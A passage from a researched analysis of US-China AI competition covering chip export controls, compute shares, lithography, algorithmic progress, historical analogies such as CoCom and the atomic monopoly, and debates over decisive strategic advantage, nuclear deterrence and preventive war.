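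A country can also isolate itself by cutting ties with foreign suppliers, customers or researchers, and this can slow its own progress. Isolation often goes together with denial, which slows the rival, because a country that stops selling to a rival also loses contact with its customers there.

### How the chip controls work

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration announced the first large-scale restrictions on China's access to AI chips, which CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes. The rules stopped companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling China their best AI chips. In comments published by CNAS (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre said the goal was to cut off China's access to leading chip technology without unduly constraining American business.

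The rules also cover many chipmaking machines, because a ban on chips alone would leave China free to make its own. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Some rules apply to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. This is essential because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

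The early rules had gaps. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains that officials underestimated how much a developer could do by connecting large numbers of weaker chips. They also set a limit on the speed of the links between chips that manufacturers could easily get around. In September 2023 the Chinese company Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese chip maker SMIC, although the controls were supposed to hold China at about 14 nanometres. (These figures are names for generations of chips, and smaller is newer.)

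The rules have since become tighter in some places and looser in others.

| What a Chinese company wants | American rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200 | The government normally refuses a licence |
| The H200 and similar or weaker AI chips | Case-by-case licences since January |
| Rented use of AI chips in another country | Licence required since 19 November for chips in data centres that provide more than a set amount |
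| High-bandwidth memory and advanced chip-making machines | Restricted |
| A wider range of older chip-making machines | Congress is considering a ban |

The January change appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It caps a chip's sales to China at half its sales in America and requires an independent American laboratory to test each shipment.

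The November rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, for nearly twenty years American export law had not treated cloud computing as an export, so a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it couldn't buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the new limit as 12 million units of processing performance per data centre or group of linked data centres. That is about 760 H200s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence, so the rule's effects won't be visible until 2027.

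### How much compute China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in America and about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China makes itself. The gap is wider when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, and finds that it had fallen over time.

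Many chips get past the controls. Epoch's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total compute, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit.) Some of the evidence comes from customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

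Chinese chip makers have grown quickly under the export controls. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* reports that they shipped about 1.65 million of the 4 million AI chips sold in China in 2025. Nvidia still had 55 percent.

Counting chips exaggerates this progress, because Chinese chips are weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. In H100 equivalents, Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, 880,000 against 23 million. The main bottleneck is memory. Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips would still be three to four years behind in 2030, though it partly makes up for this by linking more of them together. Developers also find Huawei's software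 harder to use.

So the controls seem to have kept China's share of world compute small, although it is hard to say how large it would have been without them, because American companies have also spent far more on data centres than Chinese ones.

### Why China can't print the best chips

The hardest input to replace is the machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print circuits on silicon. Only ASML makes these, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

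k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the printing process and can't go much below 0.3.

| Type of machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest feature when k = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ultraviolet (DUV), the older type | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |

SMIC gets finer features from DUV machines by printing each layer in several exposures with slightly shifted patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and can go wrong. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure succeeds 98 percent of the time. Then 82 percent of the chips work with one exposure per layer, but only 45 percent work with four. Epoch doesn't expect SMIC to get beyond roughly the 5-nanometre generation this decade, while TSMC aims to start making 1.6-nanometre chips by 2028.

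The principle of EUV is public, but building the machine is extremely difficult. No ordinary lamp produces EUV light, so the machine fires a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, turning them into a plasma that emits it. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70 percent of the light, and after 11 reflections about 2 percent is left. The light source therefore has to be very powerful and the mirrors almost perfectly smooth.

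ASML shipped its first experimental EUV machines in 2006, but chip makers began using the technology in mass production only around 2019. ASML relies on specialist suppliers, including the German companies Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the laser. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that had once dominated lithography, never brought an EUV machine to market. Much of the knowledge needed to build the machines is tacit, like the knowledge that made stealth aircraft hard to copy.

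China is trying to build its own EUV lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. Epoch thinks China is unlikely to have usable machines before 2030.

### What a shortage of chips does to developers

Chinese developers have complained about the shortage themselves. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. That December, in the technical paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed gaps in the model's general knowledge to having less training compute than the leading companies.

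The shortage also gave developers a reason to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made with slower links so that it could be sold in China under the early rules. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication between chips. Training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with about 31 million for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability that the American company Meta had released five months earlier.

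Efficiency doesn't cancel out a chip shortage, however, because the leader can use the same methods. DeepSeek published its techniques, so an American company with ten times as many chips could apply them to all of its chips.

### Compute or algorithms?

How much a chip shortage matters depends on whether AI improves mainly through more compute or through better algorithms, which get more out of the same compute. Epoch's research page *AI scaling* describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

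The export controls can't keep a well-funded Chinese developer from training one model with 10^26 operations. A company with 10,000 H200s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, could do it in about 290 days, and one with 40,000 could do it in less than 11 weeks.

Algorithmic progress also lets a follower with fewer chips reach the leader's present level later. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need about 1.3 years (ln 10 / ln 6) to reach that level through better algorithms alone.

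Other estimates range from about three to 60 times a year. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimated a range of 16 to 60 from how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. A commenter on its LessWrong version objected that a few inefficient models, among them Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. Matching an inefficient model with less compute is easier than improving on an efficient one, but a follower may care most about this kind of catching up.

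| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Delay with a tenth of the leader's compute | Delay with a twenty-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 35 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 22 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 14 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 9 months |

The table assumes that the follower gets each new algorithm as soon as the leader does and that its chip supply stays constant. If the supply doubled every year, the 15-month delay would fall to 11 months. In every case, denying the follower chips delays it but doesn't stop it. Making the shortage worse also has a diminishing effect. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, halving the follower's compute again adds less than five months.

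Epoch estimates that China has about a seventh of America's compute. At a growth rate of six times a year, that implies a delay of 13 months, but the measured lag is two to seven months. Distillation and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad may explain some of the difference. Several rival developers and hundreds of millions of users also share America's compute, so the largest training runs on each side may differ by less than a factor of seven.

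### Where better algorithms come from

The calculation leaves out the compute that developers need to discover better algorithms. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, complained in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of the company's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

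If research needs a lot of compute, denying chips to a follower also leaves it with worse algorithms to run on the chips it has. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models this by assuming that spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress. In the model, the length of tasks AI can do grows in proportion to the growth in compute, so a developer whose compute grows half as fast improves half as fast. Its delay behind the leader would keep getting longer, unlike the fixed delays in the table.

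However, many useful discoveries have taken little compute. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors used. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. But among the innovations that did take substantial compute, the amount needed has roughly doubled each year.

Some improvements also matter only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grows as models get bigger. A developer restricted to small experiments might not notice such an improvement, but it can still read about it if someone else publishes it. Cutting a rival off therefore works better when the leader also keeps its algorithms secret.

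### The case for tighter controls, and the case against

In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a July 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview, Chris McGuire argues for tighter controls. He puts China six to eight months behind and thinks it increasingly relies on American technology to stay that close. The White House said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. McGuire thinks America probably can't stop distillation completely, but that distillation replaces only part of the training process. In his view, a shortage of compute makes it harder for Chinese companies to do the rest of the training and to serve customers around the world.

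The smuggling supports him on one point. Chinese companies would have little reason to pay smugglers, or to rent chips in Thailand, if Chinese chips were good enough.

Critics reply that controls give China a motive to build its own industry and a protected market to build it in. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made this argument about the MATCH Act, the bill before Congress, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that ASML could lose up to $9 billion in sales because it could no longer supply machines to Chinese customers or maintain the ones they have. ASML therefore has a strong interest in opposing the bill, but a competitor that loses its supplier does have more reason to find another.

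China had set a goal of making its own chips long before 2022, so the controls may have sped up this effort but did not start it. Their effect on America's lead depends on whether China's industry grows faster than the restrictions hold it back. Rhodium Group's *All In* described the 2023 rules as a bet that time and innovation were on America's side, even as China sped up its search for substitutes. Three years later, America is clearly ahead on that bet in chip manufacturing, but the gap in AI models has shown no steady trend.

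Cutting a rival off also depends on allies, who lose sales and may not share the goal. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government objects to an American law that would apply to a Dutch company's sales. If the Netherlands stopped cooperating, America would lose much of its control over the input that China finds hardest to replace.

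### Britain's ban on emigrating craftsmen

Britain tried to keep its technology from rivals during the Industrial Revolution. From 1719 it punished anyone who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and later laws banned exports of textile machinery and of tools for making iron and steel. Parliament let craftsmen emigrate freely from 1824 but kept restrictions on machinery until 1843. *Damming the Flood* (1977), the historian David Jeremy's study of how these laws were enforced, found that officials couldn't stop the outflow of technology. There were too few customs officers to search every cargo, and smugglers could take a machine apart and ship the parts as other goods.

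The workers were even harder to stop because they carried their knowledge in their heads. Samuel Slater had trained in an English cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. In 1789 he sailed for America without drawings, posing as a farm worker, and by the end of 1790 he had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

| Arkwright-style cotton mill | Opened | Years after the English original |
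|---|---|---|
| Cromford, England | 1771 | |
| Ratingen, Germany | 1783–84 | 12–13 |
| Pawtucket, Rhode Island | 1790 | 19 |

Delays of 12 to 19 years are long by modern standards, but the law doesn't fully explain them, because the new mills also needed money, customers and mechanics. Britain remained the leading textile producer long after other countries had the machines, which suggests that its lead depended on more than keeping the machines from them.

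British manufacturers were divided much as American ones are now. Textile firms wanted to keep the machines from foreign competitors, while machine makers wanted the foreign orders. By the early 1840s machine makers in Belgium, France and elsewhere were meeting that demand, so the export ban was costing British machine makers sales without keeping machines out of foreign hands.

### Computers for the Soviet bloc

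From 1949 to 1994, America and its allies coordinated their bans on strategic exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Its lists covered advanced computers, although members could allow individual sales. The Soviet Union bought what it legally could and got some of the rest through front companies. In late 1983 customs officers in West Germany and Sweden seized parts of an American VAX computer bound for the Soviet Union.

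Smuggled computers were less useful than they would have been to a Western buyer, because the maker would not repair them, supply spare parts or train the staff. A few machines also could not give a whole economy modern computing. CoCom's export controls therefore probably slowed the Soviet Union even when smugglers got around them. But Soviet industry also struggled to make reliable components, and its factories had little incentive to please their customers. These weaknesses would have held back Soviet computing under free trade too, so its long lag cannot all be attributed to the export controls.

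A more important cause may have been the Soviet government's own decision in the late 1960s to base its main line of civilian computers on IBM's System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. Soviet computers at the time mostly couldn't run one another's software, and copying IBM's design offered access to a huge existing library. Sergei Lebedev, who had designed the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet computer of the day, opposed the plan.

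| | IBM | Soviet copy |
|---|---|---|
| First deliveries of System/360 or its copy | 1965 | 1972 |
| First deliveries of the next generation | 1971 | Late 1970s |

A country that copies a rival's computers can keep the gap from widening, but it can't take the lead. When the first Soviet copies of IBM's machines appeared, IBM was already delivering the successor. Soviet engineers had to work out each design without being able to ask its designers, then start again with the next one. Most civilian design work moved to the copies, though some military teams kept developing their own machines.

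Copying may have been a reasonable choice. Soviet users got working software much sooner than if their own programmers had written it all, and an original design would have relied on the same poor components. But copying left the country with fewer engineers with experience designing a modern computer from scratch.

### Learning from others takes research

Such a country loses absorptive capacity, which Cohen and Levinthal (1990) define as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and use it. A firm builds this ability mainly by doing its own research. In Kassab and Xie's laboratory race, the extra point for rounds in which both players invested was a simple version of this.

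In a simplified form of the model that Cohen and Levinthal published in 1989, a firm's progress is

M + γθS

where M is its own research, S is everyone else's, θ is the share of S that others can see, and γ is its absorptive capacity, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with M. Free copying in the earlier models amounts to setting γ at 1 for everyone, even a firm that does no research.

The formula also gives the loss from isolation. Suppose a leading country does 60 units of research a year and its rival does 40, and that γ = M / (M + 10).

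| Who can see the other's research | Leader's progress per year | Rival's progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 94 | 88 |
| Neither | 60 | 40 |
| Only the leader | 94 | 40 |

Complete separation increases the leader's yearly gain over its rival from 6 to 20, but it reduces the leader's own progress by more than a third. A third country that learned from everyone might overtake both. The leader does best if it can hide its own work and still read its rival's, as in Kokotajlo's model. American developers would lose that advantage if Chinese companies stopped publishing too.

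### Cutting off one's own side

In June 2026 the American government tried to deny foreigners AI models rather than chips, and Americans temporarily lost access too. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

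The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. It objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter of 30 June in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July.

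The 18-day interruption was too short to show whether withholding models would slow China, and slowing China doesn't seem to have been its purpose. But it shows how hard it is to cut off only foreigners when they are among a company's customers and researchers.

China has gone further in isolating itself. Nvidia sold it $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). By then the Chinese government was restricting imports of the H200 to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. About 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong, not yet allowed into the mainland. Together they have roughly two-thirds the computing power of all the AI chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. The government had let in small numbers, but ByteDance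 and Tencent had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

This leaves Chinese AI developers with less compute now but gives Chinese chip makers customers, income and experience in making chips in large numbers. The gamble may succeed if the AI contest lasts for decades, but it could set China back badly if the next few years decide it. It also weakens arguments on both sides of the American debate. Some of China's shortage is now its own choice, so the controls don't account for all of it, and lifting them would be unlikely to make China give up on building its own chips.

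## Does a lead in AI give lasting power over rivals?

Secrecy and chip controls may help America stay a few months ahead of China in AI. How much those months matter depends on what a leader can do in that time that its rivals can't later undo. A lead of a few months probably matters a good deal for hacking and spying. To turn it into lasting power over a nuclear-armed country, the leader would also have to build new weapons in large numbers, overcome the rival's nuclear forces and be willing to use its advantage.

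### The argument for a decisive advantage

The term decisive strategic advantage comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where it means an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds that the holder can "sustain that position indefinitely". The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the China analyst Dan Wang as saying that people in Silicon Valley expect someone to gain such an advantage. Superintelligent AI might cripple an enemy's command systems, or it might improve itself until no rival could catch up in science.

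In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the *Situational Awareness* series, Aschenbrenner predicts swarms of autonomous drones, impenetrable missile defences, and hacking that could disable much of an enemy's military. He also expects robots to build more robots, so that economies could grow by tens of percent a year and the leaders would far outproduce everyone else within a decade at most.

The economic part of this argument depends on rivals failing to follow. If two economies start equal and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 3 percent, the first is about ten times as large after a decade. But if the second reaches the same growth rate six months after the first, and growth doesn't keep accelerating, the first stays only 12 percent larger.

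Dario Amodei makes a more cautious case for staying ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wants AI companies to slow down, partly because AI has begun to speed up its own development. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he would have democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He fears that if China got ahead, it could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

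Amodei sees a lead partly as time to work on safety. By the measurements from late 2026, it would allow a few months, well short of the year or two he hopes for. He could get the rest only if the lead were longer or China slowed down too. Amodei proposes trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments, but acknowledges that checking their compliance would be hard. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that America and its allies already have a large advantage in compute and mainly need to avoid helping China catch up.

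Bauschard agrees that America can't simply stop developing AI, but thinks Amodei leaves out the steps between a better model and military domination. They are roughly these:

1. The leader's model gives it a new military or economic capability, rather than just higher test scores.
2. The leader puts that capability to use before its rivals have it too.
3. The capability overcomes the rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.
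4. The leader uses its advantage to stop the rivals from catching up later.

### Where a few months matter

In Sweet's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), an interview for Harvard's news service, the economist Jason Furman says he thinks having the very best model matters for cybersecurity, military espionage and some advanced research, but most other users can manage with something much worse. He compares AI models to cars that keep getting faster. A racing driver cares whether a car can go 500 miles an hour, but most people don't. Most users can also switch easily between ChatGPT and Claude, whereas people had to join Facebook if their friends were on it.

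Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra also uses hacking as the example of where a lead matters. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra says American models are six to nine months ahead, and that the lead might be closer to 18 months if Chinese companies stopped distilling them. The British tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest the lead in hacking was closer to five months in late 2026.

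A new hacking tool is ready almost as soon as a model has written it. A weapon that needs factories takes longer, and the time for which the leader alone has it depends on how fast each side can produce it:

time alone = time lead + follower's production time − leader's production time

Suppose the leader's AI designs something six months before the follower's AI does.

| What the AI designs | Leader's production time | Follower's production time | Time for which only the leader has it |
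|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking tool | Almost none | Almost none | 6 months |
| A drone, with equally fast factories | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| A drone, with faster factories in the follower's country | 24 months | 18 months | None |
| A drone, with slower factories in the follower's country | 24 months | 36 months | 18 months |

China makes most of the world's small commercial drones, so the third row may be the closest match to an American lead in AI. But a Chinese lead would add to China's existing industrial advantage. Amodei's example is therefore more plausible as a warning about a Chinese lead than as a reason to expect much from an American one.

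Even in hacking, a six-month lead doesn't guarantee control over a rival for that long, because the rival can disconnect its most important systems or repair them after an attack. But some benefits could outlast the lead. An intruder might leave hidden access in a network, and a country that used the time to fix flaws in its own software would stay safer after its rivals caught up.

### Inventing a technology and using it widely

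The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more economic power from adopting new technologies widely than from inventing them. Ding studied three industrial revolutions and focused on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which improve many industries.

One of Ding's cases is America's rise past Britain between about 1870 and 1914. Germany's experience fits poorly with the common explanation that power went to the countries that led new industries such as chemicals, electrical goods and steel. Germany led in chemicals, and by 1913 its firms made almost nine-tenths of the world's synthetic dyes. But by the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, its income per person was still about a quarter below Britain's, while America's had overtaken Britain's in the previous decade.

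Ding gives more credit to machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, which can cut metal parts accurately enough to make them interchangeable. British engineers had made many early advances, including Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe of around 1800, but Americans used the machines much more widely. Government armouries used them to make guns, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars later took up the same methods. By the 1850s the British government was buying American machines for its rifle factory. America also trained many ordinary mechanical engineers and adopted standard screw sizes, which helped machines and skills spread between industries.

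However, America had other advantages. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in 1990 that its manufactured exports relied heavily on natural resources, and increasingly so between 1880 and 1920. America also had a very large home market. There have been only three industrial revolutions to study, so it is hard to separate the effect of wide adoption from the effect of cheap ore, coal and oil.

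AI may also spread differently from machine tools. American factories needed decades to train enough engineers, but AI might eventually do much of the engineering and training itself. In that case the country with the best AI could also be the fastest to adopt it. And a few military technologies, such as the atomic bomb, have changed the balance of power without spreading through the economy.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are closer to Ding's view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. If an army takes five years to reorganise around a new kind of AI, a rival that needs four can start six months later and still finish first. Armies change faster in wartime, though. Arbel and Tokson note that Russia and Ukraine have both used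 drones that can pick and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

A country deters nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that AI is unlikely to change this. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population, a tiny economy and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. America still can't safely invade North Korea and has not been able to make it give up its weapons.

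To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's weapons, or stop them on the way. Fearon describes possible defences against each approach.

| What AI might help an attacker do | How the other side could respond |
|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and bombers | Build more of them, use decoys, or hide weapons underground or at sea |
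| Break into the systems that control nuclear weapons | Cut those systems off from outside networks |
| Shoot down incoming missiles | Use other means of delivery, such as long-range nuclear torpedoes or bombs smuggled in beforehand |

Nuclear weapons hidden in many places are hard to destroy completely. Suppose a country has hidden its weapons in 200 places, and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying those in each place. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average weapons survive in two places. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 percent chance at each place.

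Real failures wouldn't be independent. A successful attack on the command system might disable every launcher for a time, and a good decoy might save dozens. But an attacker can't rehearse the whole operation, so Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could reliably estimate the operation's chances of success.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a nuclear first strike would be worthwhile. Let π be the chance that it prevents retaliation, D the cost of retaliation and V the value of victory. Leaving out the other costs of attacking, V has to be greater than

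D(1 − π) / π

Victory has to be worth more than six times the harm from nuclear retaliation if π is 13 percent, but only a ninth of it if π is 90 percent. The paper assumes that this kind of deterrence would fail against a country with AGI, because AGI would let that country dominate its rivals in every field and leave them without a credible second strike. Fearon argues that a rival with surviving nuclear weapons could still strike back.

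Fearon admits having no good answer if AI could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. The argument is also weak on timing. If a country suddenly learned its submarines had become easy to find, it might need years to hide enough weapons elsewhere. It would be much safer if it had prepared in advance, or if its own AI were only a few months behind its rival's and could help it respond.

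For now, AI seems unlikely to give any country a reliable way to disarm China, Russia or America. But leaders could fear that a rival had found one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI made hidden weapons easier to find, every nuclear power would have to take ambiguous warnings more seriously and keep its forces closer to immediate launch. An AI lead could then increase the risk of nuclear war without giving the leading country any more power over its rival.

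Fearon compares a crisis between two countries whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome may win even if its army is weaker, and having better AI doesn't make a country care more.

### A lead that nobody uses

Arbel and Tokson argue that even if the leader found a way past its rival's defences, its lead would be temporary unless it used that lead to disable the rival for good. It could do this by conquering the other country, by destroying its ability to do AI research and watching it continually, or by threatening it with annihilation to make it submit. They think that if a policy has this aim, the aim should be stated openly, because few people would understand "winning the race" to mean a war of domination.

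The American monopoly on the atomic bomb supports doubts that a lead in AI would give lasting power over rivals. During the monopoly, some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted America to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. America proposed such control in 1946 but did not go to war when the Soviets refused. In June 1948 Stalin blockaded West Berlin, although America had about 50 atomic bombs and he had none. America broke the blockade by flying in supplies, and Stalin lifted it in May 1949, a few months before the first Soviet atomic test.

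The American monopoly on the atomic bomb ended the war with Japan on American terms, and it may have made Stalin more careful over Berlin. The Lowy Institute article similarly argues that being first with the bomb mattered greatly in the Second World War, but that it is less clear whether coming second mattered much in the Cold War.

A lead in AI could be easier to use than America's early lead in nuclear weapons. America's stockpile was small at first, and a war to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb would have killed a huge number of people. A leader in AI might be able to slow a rival's research by hacking it, with few or no deaths, or might offer the rival a share of the benefits in return for limits on its own AI. Arbel and Tokson's list of ways to keep a lead leaves out these milder options. But hacking would have to keep working as the rival improved its defences, and a bargain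 would last only while both sides found it worthwhile.

### Acting before the chance passes

A short lead can also have lasting effects if a country uses it to take something it can keep. This is why Prasad and Welch fear that even brief Chinese parity could lead to an attack on Taiwan. China could keep the island after America had regained its lead in AI. They call the pressure on leaders who think time is running out "temporal claustrophobia".

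A country that expects to fall behind can feel the same pressure. The German foreign secretary later said that in the spring of 1914 the army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, had told him that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then. Germany went to war that August. This fear was only one of several causes, but it helps explain why some German leaders preferred a war in 1914 to a later one.

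Bauschard applies the idea to America's lead. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American companies were close to AGI, they might decide that their own time to act was running out and move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI development. Widening America's lead to protect the country could therefore provoke the conflict that the lead was supposed to deter.

There is reason to doubt that a few months' change in AI would decide whether China invades Taiwan. Dan Wang points out that Beijing has wanted Taiwan for about seventy years, and that it can't take working chip factories by force. An invasion would also need months of preparation that other countries could see. A window of opportunity would tempt leaders only if they could see it clearly and expected it to stay open long enough for them to act. Seeing it clearly is hard when different models rank first on different tests.

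### Why a rival might strike first

The case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if this were true and other countries knew it, racing would be extremely dangerous, because a rival would have good reason to attack before the project was finished.

Suppose two equally strong countries share benefits worth 100, so each has 50. One of them is about to build superintelligence, which would leave the other with 10 from then on. A war now would leave each side 20 worse off and give each an even chance of taking everything.

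| What the follower does | What it expects to get |
|---|---|
| Accepts the leader's future dominance | 10 |
| Fights now | 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 |

The follower does better by fighting, though both countries would prefer to keep 50 each. The leader could prevent the war by promising to leave its rival at least 30, but nothing would force it to keep the promise once it was dominant. *Demonstrating Restraint* looks at ways to make such promises more believable. For instance, a government might write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI follows, or build hardware that prevents the AI from having certain capabilities.

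The follower's choice also depends on how likely it thinks the leader's AI is to be decisive. If it put the chance at 40 percent and otherwise expected to keep its 50, waiting would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 34, which is better than war. In this example it attacks only if it puts the chance above 50 percent. If the war were nuclear and each side lost 60, fighting would be worse than submission, so Katzke and Futerman think a rival would be more likely to try a limited attack with hacking or conventional weapons and hope that the leader didn't escalate.

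They see three ways in which America could race without a serious risk of such an attack:

- **China might not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have less reason to race.
- **America might keep its progress secret.** This would be very hard with such a large project.
- **China might think it had a good chance of winning.** The two would then have to be dangerously close, with no time to spare for safety.

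The argument holds only under demanding conditions. Katzke and Futerman say the advantage would have to come suddenly, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and would have to defeat nuclear deterrents. If AI couldn't do this, as Fearon expects, a rival would have much less to fear and much less reason to attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find preventive war hard to predict. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Cyberattacks might not stop a large AI programme. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again if they could see that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

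Katzke and Futerman conclude that countries that understood these dangers would all prefer that nobody built superintelligence. Each would race only if it expected the others to, so an agreement could hold if they could reliably check on one another.

### Deterrence by sabotage

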